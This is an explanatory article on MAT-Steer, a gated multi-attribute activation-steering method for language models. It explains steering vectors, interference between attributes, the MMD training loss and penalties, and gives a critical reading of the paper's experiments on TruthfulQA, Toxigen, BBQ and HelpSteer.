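# MAT-Steer: steering several attributes of a language model at once

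## Why is it hard to steer several attributes at once?

MAT-Steer (Multi-Attribute Targeted Steering) is a method for changing several attributes of a language model's output at once, such as making its answers more truthful, less toxic and less biased. It leaves the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) unchanged and edits the intermediate results that the model computes as it writes. This approach, called activation steering, often works well for one attribute, but edits for two or more tend to interfere with each other. MAT-Steer is meant to prevent that interference.

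### Activations and steering vectors

A language model handles text as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. LLaMA-7B, a 2023 Meta model widely used in this field, has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, another block processes each token separately, and the layer adds both results to the list. The list for the word "bank" therefore starts out the same in every text and reflects more of its context with each layer. An activation is this list for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's activation to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

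One can treat an activation as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. Some directions in that space correspond to recognisable qualities of the text, and activation steering exploits this by moving the point:

f(a) = a + αθ

Here a is the activation, θ is the steering vector, or direction of the move, and α sets the move's strength. The model then continues its computation with the shifted activation.

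Researchers find θ from positive samples, which are prompts with responses that show the desired side of an attribute, and negative samples, which show the undesired side. They run both sets through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer. The most common method subtracts the average negative activation from the average positive one. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and helpful responses averaged (4, 1) while unhelpful ones averaged (2, 1). The helpfulness vector would be (2, 0), and at strength α = 1 it would change a token's activation from (1, 3) to (3, 3). Steering doesn't require retraining the model, and an operator can change α or drop the vector between requests.

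### Inference-Time Intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the standard methods, usually called ITI. (Some later papers, including the one on MAT-Steer, use the name for activation steering in general.) The attribute was truthfulness, and the data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The team rearranged the set into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each labeled true or false.

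ITI first finds where in the model to intervene. Li and colleagues fed each pair to the model and recorded every attention head's output at the last token. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts from that head's output alone whether the answer is true. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy on pairs it had not been trained on. The team kept only the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 of them in the tuned setup for LLaMA-7B. For each of these heads, they computed the vector from the average output on false answers to the average output on true ones, and scaled it by how widely the head's outputs spread in that direction. ITI adds these vectors at every step as the model generates its answer.

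Li and colleagues scored the answers by multiplying the share that were truthful by the share that were informative, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by replying "I have no comment" to every question. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, ITI raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The gain depended on the direction used. On plain LLaMA-7B, the mean-difference direction raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probe's own direction and 31.2% for a random one.

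Those models are old now, and newer tests show weaker results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, ran ITI on six open models and found an average relative gain of 16.2% in the same combined score. On Llama 2 7B, however, the score fell from 0.567 to 0.509. The truthful share rose from 93.7% to 95.7%, but the informative share dropped from 63.0% to 54.9%. Steering for truthfulness had also reduced informativeness, an unintended effect known as interference. Interference can occur even when steering only one attribute.

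### Merging the data or adding the vectors

*Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MAT-Steer, considers two simple ways to extend the single-attribute recipe to several attributes. One pools the samples for all attributes and learns a single vector from them. The other learns a vector for each attribute and adds them up.

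Adding the vectors for two attributes can weaken or cancel their effects. If the helpfulness vector is (2, 0), as above, and the low-bias vector is (−2, 1), their sum is (0, 1). The sum no longer pushes toward helpfulness, and its push toward low bias, measured along the low-bias vector, is a fifth of the original. Increasing one vector's strength doesn't restore both pushes. Doubling the helpfulness vector changes the sum to (2, 1), which restores the full push toward helpfulness but moves the activation away from low bias. The sum pushes toward both attributes only if the low-bias strength is between 80% and 100% of the helpfulness strength, and at 90% each attribute keeps a tenth of its original push.

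Merging the data leads to the same problem. With the mean-difference recipe and equal amounts of data for each attribute, the merged vector is the average of the two separate vectors, (0, 0.5), which again does nothing for helpfulness. With nine helpfulness samples for every bias sample, the merged vector is (1.6, 0.1), so the relative size of the datasets in effect determines which attribute the vector favors.

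Real vectors also conflict, though less sharply than this. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured the angles between vectors for conversational tones in Llama 3.2 3B, using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. "Concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45. If two vectors of equal length stand at that angle, their sum pushes in each vector's direction only 55% as far as that vector would alone. "Casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46, so their sum overshoots on both. The vectors also differ in length. Those for personality traits differed by a factor of up to 2.8 at one layer, and the longest vector then dominates the sum. The trait with the longest vector changed with depth, so a correction that suits one layer may not suit another.

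Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) tested the effect on behaviour in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat on five behaviours: myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), wealth seeking, agreeableness, anti-immigration views and political sycophancy. For each behaviour they computed a vector from 500 two-choice questions, then counted how often the steered model picked the answer that matched the behaviour. When applied one at a time, four of the five vectors could either raise or lower that count, while the sycophancy vector had almost no effect.

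The authors then combined all five vectors into one in eight ways. They summed or averaged the vectors, with or without the strengths that had worked best individually, and either added or subtracted the result. They called the outcome "largely unsuccessful". Only myopia still shifted substantially in the intended direction. Wealth seeking no longer shifted under any combination, and adding the combined vector generally made anti-immigration answers rarer when it should have made them more common. Some combinations broke the model so badly that it gave nearly the same answer to every question.

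Van der Weij and colleagues got better results when they injected each vector at a different layer, from layer 11 to layer 15. Myopia and wealth seeking then shifted about as much as when each was steered alone, but the shifts in agreeableness and anti-immigration views were smaller and less reliable. All of these results come from one small model answering two-choice questions, and the researchers acknowledged that another way of combining vectors might succeed. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) offers some support for this. It studies adding vectors for language, jailbreaking and conciseness, and reports reliable results once each vector has a suitable layer and strength. Adding vectors can therefore work, but someone has to find the right layers and strengths, and the search grows with every attribute because the strengths depend on one another.

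Part of the difficulty is that even a single steering vector can be unreliable. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested single vectors on 40 datasets, most of them about one behaviour or persona each, with two models. For each input, they varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how steeply the model's preference for the answer matching the behaviour rose. A negative slope means that the vector shifts the model's preference away from that answer. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs had negative slopes, and some behaviours hardly responded to steering.

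Irrelevant details of format, such as whether the matching answer was labelled A or B, explained part of the variation, even though Tan and colleagues had shuffled the letters when they built the vectors. The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models (a rank correlation of 0.77), which suggests that the difficulty depends more on the behaviour and its samples than on the particular model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also reports that steering works worse when the differences between positive and negative activations vary widely in direction across examples, and when the two groups of activations overlap. A method that steers several attributes has these weaknesses for each one. A vector can also have a good average effect while making results worse on a large group of prompts.

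### The same push on every token

Even with a perfect set of vectors, the formula f(a) = a + αθ gives every token the same push, whether it needs one or not. In the two-number example, a token at (2, 1) moves to (4, 1), where the helpful responses lie. A token that started at (4, 1) moves to (6, 1), past the helpful average and possibly to a point where the model's later layers produce poor text. Nguyen and colleagues point out this overcorrection. It gets worse with several attributes, because each token then takes several pushes and may need none of them.

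In *Steering When Necessary*, Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that ITI's uniform strength can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In their test on Llama 2 7B Chat, ITI raised the share of truthful answers from 66.8% to 94.5% but cut the share of informative answers from 99.5% to 80.6%. The combined score rose, unlike in the test by Wang and colleagues, but the two results are hard to compare because the unsteered model was far more informative in this setup. Cheng, Gan and colleagues' method checks the activations after each token and steers only when the answer seems to be going wrong. When it steers, it also deletes the last ten tokens and writes them again. This kept 85.8% of answers informative and raised the combined score from ITI's 76.1% to 80.6%.

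Selective steering alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Without the step that goes back and rewrites, the combined score was 62.1%, below the unsteered model's. Choosing which tokens to leave unsteered seems to help, but the correction also has to be made in time.

Attributes can conflict within a single reply. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of raising helpfulness while reducing toxicity, and helpfulness can clash with low bias in the same way. Suppose a user asks, "How has immigration harmed the job market?" The question presupposes harm. A reply that is helpful in the sense of answering what was asked would list harms and so accept the slant. A reply with low bias has to question the premise or bring in evidence on the other side, but steering too strongly toward low bias may give the user a lecture or generalities instead of an answer.

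The conflict also varies across the reply. If a draft opens with "Immigration has taken jobs from local workers", the words that present a disputed claim as settled need correcting for bias. A later phrase that only names an industry or a year needs no such correction, so steering it risks damaging the reply for no benefit.

Duy Nguyen, Archiki Prasad, Elias Stengel-Eskin and Mohit Bansal developed MAT-Steer at UNC Chapel Hill. They posted the paper on 18 February 2025, published it that July at the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) meeting in Vienna, and revised it in July 2026. Their method learns a separate steering vector for each attribute and encourages the vectors to be at right angles to one another, so that steering one attribute interferes less with the others. A learned gate sets how strongly each vector acts on each token, so that steering shifts the tokens that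 need correction and leaves the rest nearly unchanged.

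## How does MAT-Steer learn its vectors and decide where to apply them?

MAT-Steer works at one layer of the model and trains the vectors and gates for all attributes together. A vector's length sets the largest push a token can receive, and the gate scales that push down.

### The gate

The gate for attribute t is

Gₜ(a) = sigmoid(wₜ·a + bₜ)

Here a is a token's activation, wₜ is a learned list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and bₜ is a learned number. Multiplying each number in the activation by its weight, summing the results and adding bₜ gives a score. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Scores of −2.2, 0 and 2.2 become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

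Suppose each activation has two numbers and the first is near 5 in positive samples. A gate with weights (−2, 0) and b = 8.2 gives a token at (3, 4) a score of 2.2, so the token receives 90% of the push. A token at (5, 4) scores −1.8 and receives 14%. ITI's probes compute the same kind of weighted sum, but ITI uses the probes' accuracy to choose attention heads, whereas MAT-Steer uses each token's score to set the size of its push.

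The gate takes only one token's activation as input, but that activation carries information from earlier tokens. The bias gate can therefore be high for the word "harmed" in a loaded question and low for the same word in a medical report.

MAT-Steer scales each attribute's whole vector by a single number. *GAPS* (2026) describes a method that gates each dimension of the activation separately. It steers a dimension only if that dimension separates desired from undesired examples and its current value is more typical of the undesired examples.

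### The edit and the rescaling

With T attributes, the edited activation is

f(a) = a + G₁(a)θ₁ + G₂(a)θ₂ + … + G_T(a)θ_T

The gates replace the fixed strength α of ordinary activation steering. If every gate were 1, the formula would add up all the vectors and have the cancellation problems described earlier. All gates take the original activation as input, so the order of the attributes makes no difference.

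MAT-Steer then rescales the result to the original activation's length:

f(a) × ‖a‖ / ‖f(a)‖

The bars stand for a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Nguyen and colleagues add this step so that steering changes the activation's direction but not its length. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) also preserves the length after each edit.

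For example, a token's activation might be a = (3, 4), which has length 5, with steering vectors θ₁ = (2, 0) and θ₂ = (0, −2). If the gates are 0.9 and 0.1, the edit adds (1.8, 0) and (0, −0.2), which gives (4.8, 3.8). Rescaling this from length 6.12 to length 5 gives about (3.92, 3.10). With both gates at 1, the edit gives (5, 2), which rescales to about (4.64, 1.86). The low gate on θ₂ thus prevents most of a shift that the token doesn't need.

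Rescaling can also make vectors at right angles interfere with each other. In the example with gates of 0.9 and 0.1, the second number falls from 4 to 3.10, but θ₂ accounts for only 0.2 of that drop. The rest comes from rescaling, because θ₁ makes the activation longer and restoring the original length shrinks the second number too. It would fall to 3.20 even if the gate on θ₂ were exactly 0. The effect is large here because each vector is 40% as long as the activation. Adding a vector a tenth as long as the activation and at right angles to it would shrink everything else by only about 0.5%.

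### Matching whole distributions

Training aims to make the edited negative activations look, as a group, like the positive ones. Nguyen and colleagues measure the remaining gap with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of points through the similarity of pairs. The similarity comes from a Gaussian kernel, whose usual form is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and MAT-Steer uses σ = 2. Identical points then have a similarity of 1, points at distance 2 have 0.61, and points at distance 4 have 0.14. The squared MMD is

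(average similarity within the positive set) + (average similarity within the edited negative set) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If the sets have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. If the sets lie apart, the similarity between them is lower and the result is positive. The paper writes the same quantity as a squared distance between two averages, after a function φ has mapped every activation into a much larger space:

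L_MMD = Σₜ ‖ average of φ(a) over attribute t's positive activations − average of φ(f(a)) over its negative ones ‖²

The kernel makes it possible to compute this distance without ever working out φ.

MMD needs only a group of good responses and a group of bad ones, so it doesn't require a good and a bad response to the same prompt. It can use a toxic reply that has no harmless counterpart in the dataset, which a loss that compared paired responses couldn't do. The groups can also differ in size, as in the standard estimate in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), which takes n points from one distribution and m from the other.

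MMD also captures differences that a comparison of averages misses. Suppose that activations are single numbers, that every positive one equals 4, and that half of the negative ones equal 0 while the other half equal 4. The averages differ by 2. Adding 2 to every negative activation makes the averages match, but the negative activations are then 2 and 6, and the squared MMD falls only from 0.43 to 0.35. Adding 4 to just the activations at 0 also makes the averages match, and it reduces the squared MMD to 0. A loss based on averages would be zero for both edits, while MMD is lower for the selective one. MMD therefore works well with a gate, which can learn to move only the activations that need to change.

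*Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022) gives the general result. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the negative squared distance replaces the kernel, MMD compares only their averages.

The size of this advantage in practice depends on the bandwidth. A common choice, also used in *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020), is the median distance between the data points. MAT-Steer instead uses a fixed value of 2, which works well if typical activations lie a few units apart. At a distance of 20, the similarity would be about 10⁻²², and small moves would barely change the loss. At a distance of 0.2, all similarities would be close to 1, and MMD would behave almost like a comparison of averages. Activations differ in scale between models and layers, so it is worth checking the bandwidth when applying the method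 to a new model.

For one attribute, the edit can move activations only in one direction, by an amount that varies between activations, so some differences that MMD detects will remain. Because the loss compares activations rather than text, training also relies on the assumption that a model with activations more like those of truthful answers will write more truthful answers.

### Three penalties

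The MMD loss applies the edit only to negative samples, so it gives the gates no reason to stay low on text that is already fine. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a penalty on positive samples:

L_pos = Σₜ Σ Gₜ(a)², summed over attribute t's positive activations

Another penalty covers negative samples:

L_sparse = Σₜ Σ |Gₜ(a)|, summed over attribute t's negative activations

This is an L1 penalty, meaning that it grows in proportion to the gate's value and not to its square. The last penalty concerns the vectors alone:

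L_ortho = Σₜ Σₛ cos(θₜ, θₛ)², summed over all pairs of different attributes t and s

It is zero when all the vectors are at right angles. The full training loss adds the three penalties, each multiplied by a weight, to the MMD loss:

L = L_MMD + λ_pos L_pos + λ_sparse L_sparse + λ_ortho L_ortho

The training data labels whole responses as positive or negative, rather than individual tokens, so every token in a response shares its label, even words like "the". The gates can still become selective. Activations for "the" are probably similar in both groups, so moving them does little to reduce the MMD loss, and the penalties keep the gate low. For a word that mostly occurs in biased responses, the reduction in MMD can outweigh the penalties, so the gate can open.

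The sparsity penalty sums the truthfulness gate over untruthful samples, the toxicity gate over toxic samples, and so on. This is narrower than Nguyen and colleagues' description of the penalty as a way to limit how many vectors act on a token. Reducing the MMD loss requires each gate to open on these same samples, so the penalty opposes the MMD loss there. This opposition is useful up to a point, because it reserves large edits for the tokens where they help most.

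Interference between attributes would arise when a gate opens on another attribute's data, but no term in the loss directly penalises this. If the truthfulness gate opens on a toxic sample, the penalty is only indirect. The edit f(a) includes every attribute's vector, so an unhelpful push from the truthfulness vector can raise the MMD loss for toxicity. On a harmless sample from the toxicity data, the truthfulness gate can take any value without affecting the loss, because positive activations are left unedited and L_pos includes only the toxicity gate. A response rated for several attributes can belong to several sets, which closes part of this gap.

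The sparsity penalty also doesn't produce exact zeros. Nguyen and colleagues say they chose an L1 penalty because L1 penalties are known for setting many values to zero, but this works when training can set the penalized number freely. A gate is the output of a sigmoid, which approaches 0 as the score falls but never reaches it, and the penalty's effect on the score fades as the gate closes. Every token therefore still receives a little of every vector. A gate of 0.01 adds 1% of the vector, which probably matters little.

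Eshraghi and colleagues instead use gates that are always 0 or 1, and tokens with a 0 are left unchanged. They fix in advance what share of tokens to steer, and their simpler gate picks the tokens whose activations align least with the desired behaviour. Unlike a sigmoid, a gate like this is difficult to train by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters in small steps, because a small change in the score usually leaves the gate's value unchanged.

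L_pos squares the gate value, so it weakens faster than L_sparse as a gate closes. With equal weights and a gate of 0.1, the downward pressure on the score is five times stronger for a negative token than for a positive one. L_pos exerts more pressure only when the gate is above 0.5. The penalties alone would close a gate below 0.5 faster on text that needs correction than on text that doesn't, and only the MMD loss counteracts this.

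Training can also lower both penalties without making the edits smaller. Halving a gate and doubling its vector leaves the edit unchanged, since the two are multiplied, but it halves L_sparse and quarters L_pos. No term limits the length of the vectors, and L_ortho depends only on their angles. So a gate of 0.3 can still produce a large edit if its vector is long. Comparing one attribute's gate across tokens is safer than interpreting its absolute value.

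The loss also encourages orthogonality without enforcing it. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for a handful of orthogonal vectors, but training leaves some overlap when that reduces the rest of the loss. For example, Ghasemi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for "concise" and "expert". L_ortho squares each cosine and counts each pair twice, so a pair with this cosine would add about 0.4 to L_ortho, or 0.04 to the total loss at the weight of 0.1 used for question answering. Squaring also penalizes positive and negative cosines equally, although only vectors with a negative cosine cancel each other.

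Some overlap can be reasonable, because related attributes such as helpfulness and correctness may share part of a direction, and forcing their vectors to be at right angles could remove something that both need. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) enforces exact right angles, while *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) sets aside part of the space for attributes to share. Even exact right angles don't guarantee independent behaviour, because later layers can mix the directions.

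### Training and running the method

MAT-Steer edits the output of the self-attention block at one layer near the middle of the model. This is layer 14 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and layer 16 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, both 2024 models. For question answering, the loss weights are 0.9 for L_pos and L_sparse and 0.1 for L_ortho. These weights are a poor guide to the real balance between the terms, because the gate penalties, L_pos and L_sparse, are written as sums over tokens, while the MMD loss uses averages. As written, the penalties count for more in a larger batch, unless the code divides by the number of tokens.

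Each training batch contains equal numbers of positive and negative samples for every attribute. Nguyen and colleagues do this to keep the loss stable. It also prevents the attribute with the most samples from dominating the vector, as happens when datasets are merged.

Each attribute has 2d + 1 parameters, where d is the length of an activation: d for its vector, d for the gate's weights and one for bₜ. When d = 4,096, that is 8,193 parameters. Three attributes need 24,579, about 0.0003% of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, also leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Its smallest addition to one 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has 8,192 parameters, almost the same as one MAT-Steer attribute, but LoRA usually makes larger additions to matrices in many layers.

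MAT-Steer also resembles LoRA fine-tuning in form, since its edit is in effect a tiny neural network with one hidden unit per attribute, inserted at a single layer. The two methods differ more in how they learn. LoRA fine-tuning adjusts its weights based on the text the model produces, which requires calculations back through many layers. MAT-Steer's loss depends only on activations at the chosen layer, so one can record those activations once and train without running the model again.

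When the model answers a user, MAT-Steer edits only the activations of the query's tokens. The edits still affect the answer, because later layers use these edited activations when they process each new token. But the gates' values depend only on the query and are set before the model writes its first word, so they can't adjust if the reply drifts toward a biased claim halfway through. The method of Cheng, Gan and colleagues can adjust, since it checks the activations after each new token. Eshraghi and colleagues' main method also adapts as the reply develops, steering more often when recent tokens have stayed off target.

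MAT-Steer trains on the tokens of both the prompt and the response, but when it runs, it edits only the prompt's tokens. This creates a mismatch when the data contain a good and a bad answer to the same question, as TruthfulQA does. A token's activation depends only on the text up to that point, so the question's tokens have identical activations in the positive and the negative sample. For those tokens, the MMD loss has no difference to correct, and the penalties favour a closed gate. In the paper's example, however, the bias gate opens on "harmed" in the user's question about immigration. It must have learned to do so from the tokens of responses, or from prompts that appear with only one kind of response.

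## What did the authors' experiments show?

Nguyen and colleagues tested MAT-Steer on three multiple-choice datasets, one each for truthfulness, toxicity and bias, and on a fourth dataset of open-ended writing tasks. MAT-Steer beat every method they compared it with. On the multiple-choice tests, it led the next-best method by 0.9 to 3.3 points, depending on the model and dataset.

### The four datasets

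TruthfulQA gives several true and several false answers to each question. Nguyen and colleagues report MC2, the true answers' share of the total probability the model gives to the listed answers. If the true answers have a combined probability of 0.03 and the false ones 0.02, the model scores 60% on that question. They call this number accuracy, but an average of 60% doesn't mean the model picked a true answer 60% of the time.

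Toxigen is a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, and many of the hateful ones contain no slurs or other obvious signs. Nguyen and colleagues present it as a test of whether a model avoids toxic output. They score it by multiple-choice accuracy but don't say what the choices are. In the usual multiple-choice version, the model judges whether a statement is hateful, which measures how well it recognises toxicity rather than how often it writes toxic text.

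BBQ tests social bias with questions about short scenes. A scene might mention a young person and an old person, and the question might ask which of them struggled with a phone app. The choices are the two people and an answer such as "can't be determined", which is correct unless the scene says who struggled. A model that relies on stereotypes picks the old person.

HelpSteer contains prompts and responses that people rated from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Nguyen and colleagues treated ratings of 3 and 4 as positive and lower ones as negative, and sampled 500 positive and 500 negative responses for each attribute. They then had GPT-4 rate the steered models' responses on the same five attributes. MAT-Steer wins a comparison if its response has the higher average rating.

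The team used Llama-3.1-8B, its chat version and Qwen2.5-7B. For question answering, they trained on the combined data for all three attributes and then tested on each dataset separately, so no method could be given a special truthfulness setting for TruthfulQA.

### The methods it competed with

The simplest baseline is in-context learning, which puts worked examples in the prompt. Two others fine-tune the model with LoRA, which trains a set of added weights called an adapter. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good responses, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer good responses to bad ones. Two more baselines train a separate LoRA adapter for each attribute. "Merge" combines the adapters into one, while "RAdapt" trains a router that chooses among them for each input.

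The other four baselines steer activations. They are ITI; ICV (in-context vectors), which extracts a vector from example responses; NL-ITI, which replaces ITI's linear probes with nonlinear ones; and LITO, which generates answers at several steering strengths and learns which to keep, or declines to answer. ITI, NL-ITI and LITO were designed for truthfulness, but the experiments also test them on toxicity and bias.

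The tuning also favoured MAT-Steer. Nguyen and colleagues used development data to choose its layer and loss weights, but ran the steering baselines with the settings the original papers used for TruthfulQA. Those settings suited a single attribute and often older models. They did tune the fine-tuning baselines on development data, but the final learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ is low for supervised LoRA training, which commonly uses about 10⁻⁴. Some of these baselines might do better with more tuning.

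The comparison leaves out an obvious baseline: learning a steering vector for each attribute and adding the vectors up. This is one of the two simple approaches that MAT-Steer is supposed to improve on. The ITI baseline covers the other, since it learns from the merged data. The Merge baseline combines separately trained weights, so we can't tell from its result how summed steering vectors would have performed.

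### Results on question answering

These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, with the average of the three added:

| Method | TruthfulQA (MC2) | Toxigen | BBQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.91 | 48.10 | 51.77 | 49.93 |
| ITI | 52.68 | 52.55 | 53.45 | 52.89 |
| DPO | 56.10 | 55.94 | 57.51 | 56.52 |
| LITO | 58.63 | 54.08 | 58.14 | 56.95 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.94 | 57.59 | 60.32 | 59.95 |

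MAT-Steer scored 10 points higher than the unsteered model on average. The 3% gain in the paper's abstract is MAT-Steer's average lead over LITO, in percentage points. On Toxigen, the closest method is DPO rather than LITO, and it trails MAT-Steer by 1.65 points.

MAT-Steer's average lead over LITO shrinks to 2.1 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.5 points on the Llama chat model, where its lead on Toxigen is only 0.88 points. MAT-Steer still raised the chat model's scores by 9 points on average, nearly as much as on plain Llama, so the lead is smaller partly because the competing methods did better.

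Nguyen and colleagues give no error bars and no results from repeated training runs, so it is hard to know how much a lead of one or two points means. The test set contained half of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, or about 408. If each question were scored right or wrong, a score near 60% would have a standard error of 2.4 points. The uncertainty about a difference between two methods is probably smaller, because MC2 varies less across questions than right-or-wrong scores do and all methods were tested on the same questions. The 12-point gain over the unsteered model is well beyond this uncertainty, but the 1.13-point lead over LITO on the chat model may fall within it.

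A more basic limitation is that these three attributes hardly seem to conflict. Every baseline raised all three scores on all three models. Even ITI, which merges the data and steers uniformly, gained 2.8 points on TruthfulQA, 4.5 on Toxigen and 1.7 on BBQ with plain Llama. In a multiple-choice test, truthfulness, low toxicity and low bias may all require rejecting a common but false belief. MAT-Steer gained more than the baselines, but none of them showed the trade-off between attributes that it is meant to prevent.

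### Results on open-ended writing

HelpSteer should be a harder test of conflict between attributes, since a longer and more complex answer is often less coherent. With plain Llama, MAT-Steer won 71.56% of comparisons with ITI, 62.88% with DPO, 59.75% with SFT and 55.82% with LITO, which came closest to matching it. Its highest win rate, 74.35%, was over merged adapters. About 300 independent prompts would be enough to tell 55.82% from an even split, and the test set probably has more than that, so the lead over LITO is unlikely to come from luck in the choice of prompts. Another training run could still give a different result.

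The scoring makes it hard to see which attributes improved. A method wins on the average of five ratings, so a large gain in one attribute can hide a loss in another. Longer and more elaborate answers also score higher on two of the five, complexity and verbosity, so a method could win many comparisons by writing more without being more correct. Separate scores for each attribute would show whether that happened. It is also unclear how ties were counted, because the two sides' win rates always add up to 100%, although averages of five ratings on a short scale should sometimes be equal.

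Nguyen and colleagues also varied the number of HelpSteer attributes from one to five. Between one and four attributes, MAT-Steer's win-rate margin over SFT grew by 5.65 points and its margin over ITI grew by 8.98 points. This result bears most directly on steering many attributes together, and it fits the claim that MAT-Steer copes better as attributes are added. But a win rate depends on both methods, so the margin would also grow if MAT-Steer's responses got slightly worse with each added attribute and ITI's got much worse.

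In another test, the models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA questions and were scored on BLEU accuracy, the share of answers whose wording is closer to the correct reference answers than to the incorrect ones. MAT-Steer scored 45.97%, LITO 45.23%, SFT 43.83% and ITI 41.58%. Nguyen and colleagues use this as a check on fluency, but an answer can share many words with a reference and still read badly. The comparison also leaves out the unsteered model, so it can't show whether steering reduced fluency.

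### Less data, and steering on top of other methods

MAT-Steer needed little training data. With 10% of the roughly 327 TruthfulQA training questions, or about 33, it scored 60.05%. That kept more than four-fifths of its gain with all the data and beat SFT and DPO trained on all of it. On all three datasets, MAT-Steer matched or beat both fully trained fine-tuning methods with less than 20% of the data. This makes sense for a method with about 8,000 parameters per attribute, though the comparison depends on how well the team tuned the fine-tuning baselines. The paper reports the full-data scores slightly inconsistently, as 55.98% for DPO and 54.12% for SFT in the text but 56.10% and 54.02% in the main table.

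Steering and fine-tuning can also work together. Adding MAT-Steer to a DPO-trained model raised its scores by about 7 points on each dataset, to 63.53% on TruthfulQA, 63.09% on Toxigen and 64.57% on BBQ. The combination beat MAT-Steer alone by 1.6 points on TruthfulQA, 5.5 on Toxigen and 4.3 on BBQ. Results with SFT were similar, except that the TruthfulQA score of 61.50% was slightly below the 61.94% of MAT-Steer alone. Adding fine-tuning to steering therefore seems to help with toxicity and bias, but little with truthfulness. For someone who is able to fine-tune, these combinations may be the most useful result in the paper, since their gains over MAT-Steer alone on toxicity and bias are larger than MAT-Steer's lead over its closest rival on either dataset.

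### Which parts of the method matter?

An ablation removes or adds parts of a method to find out what each contributes. Nguyen and colleagues did it in both directions. In the first version of the paper they started with the MMD loss alone, which scored 53.82% on TruthfulQA, and added one penalty at a time. Later they started with the full method and took away one part at a time. The changes, in points, were:

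| Part | Added to the MMD loss alone | Removed from the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on positive samples | +1.66 | −4.57 |
| Sparsity penalty | +2.91 | −3.86 |
| Orthogonality penalty | +0.55 | −2.25 |
| Rescaling to the original length | no test | −2.06 |

The two penalties that keep the gates low matter more than orthogonality, both when each component is added alone and when each is removed from the full method, although the more important of the two differs between these tests. Limiting where the vectors act therefore appears to help more than controlling the angles between them, at least for truthfulness. Each penalty also helps more as part of the full method than on its own. The paper's text attributes the 3.86-point drop to the wrong penalty.

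All of these scores come from TruthfulQA, so they can't show that any part of the method reduces interference between attributes. If removing the orthogonality penalty lowered the truthfulness score by 2.25 points but raised the toxicity and bias scores by as much, the ablation would look the same. Testing interference would require scores on all three datasets with and without the penalty, ideally along with the scores of a vector trained for each attribute alone.

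The token-selection experiment compares MAT-Steer's gates with steering every token equally, steering only the last token of the prompt, and steering random tokens, on all three datasets. Steering every token scored 58.09% on TruthfulQA, 55.92% on Toxigen and 59.74% on BBQ, well above the random and last-token versions. MAT-Steer beat it by 3.85, 1.67 and 0.58 points respectively. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that choosing the right tokens matters, and that steering fewer tokens isn't enough.

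That table mixes up two models, however. Its caption gives the model as Llama-3.1-8B, and the MAT-Steer row matches the Llama results, but the unsteered row (54.06%, 52.27% and 56.71%) is identical to the one for Qwen2.5-7B. The row for steering every token may also come from Qwen, because its TruthfulQA and BBQ scores are exactly those of ITI on Qwen. If so, it should be compared with MAT-Steer's Qwen scores, which would increase MAT-Steer's lead to 6.27, 4.49 and 2.85 points. But if the row shows ITI, the two methods differ in their vectors, layers and training as well as in token selection, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

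ParaDetox, a dataset that pairs toxic sentences with neutral rewrites, provides more direct evidence about the gate. The toxicity gate averaged 0.61 on the toxic text and 0.08 on the neutral text. Since both versions of a sentence are about the same thing, the topic can't explain the difference, though the gate may be responding to little more than swear words. This is good evidence that the toxicity gate opens mainly where it should. It doesn't show what the truthfulness and bias gates do on the same sentences, so we can't tell from it how much the attributes interfere.

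### The FaithEval result

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the gains carry over to a dataset not used in training. They used part of *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of how closely models stick to a given text. To build that part, Ming and colleagues took about 1,000 school science questions, picked a wrong answer to each and had a language model write a passage supporting it. In one example, the passage describes wood as magnetic, and the question is why a branch floats on water. MAT-Steer scored 56.89%, ahead of LITO at 53.83%, SFT at 52.41% and in-context learning at 48.68%.

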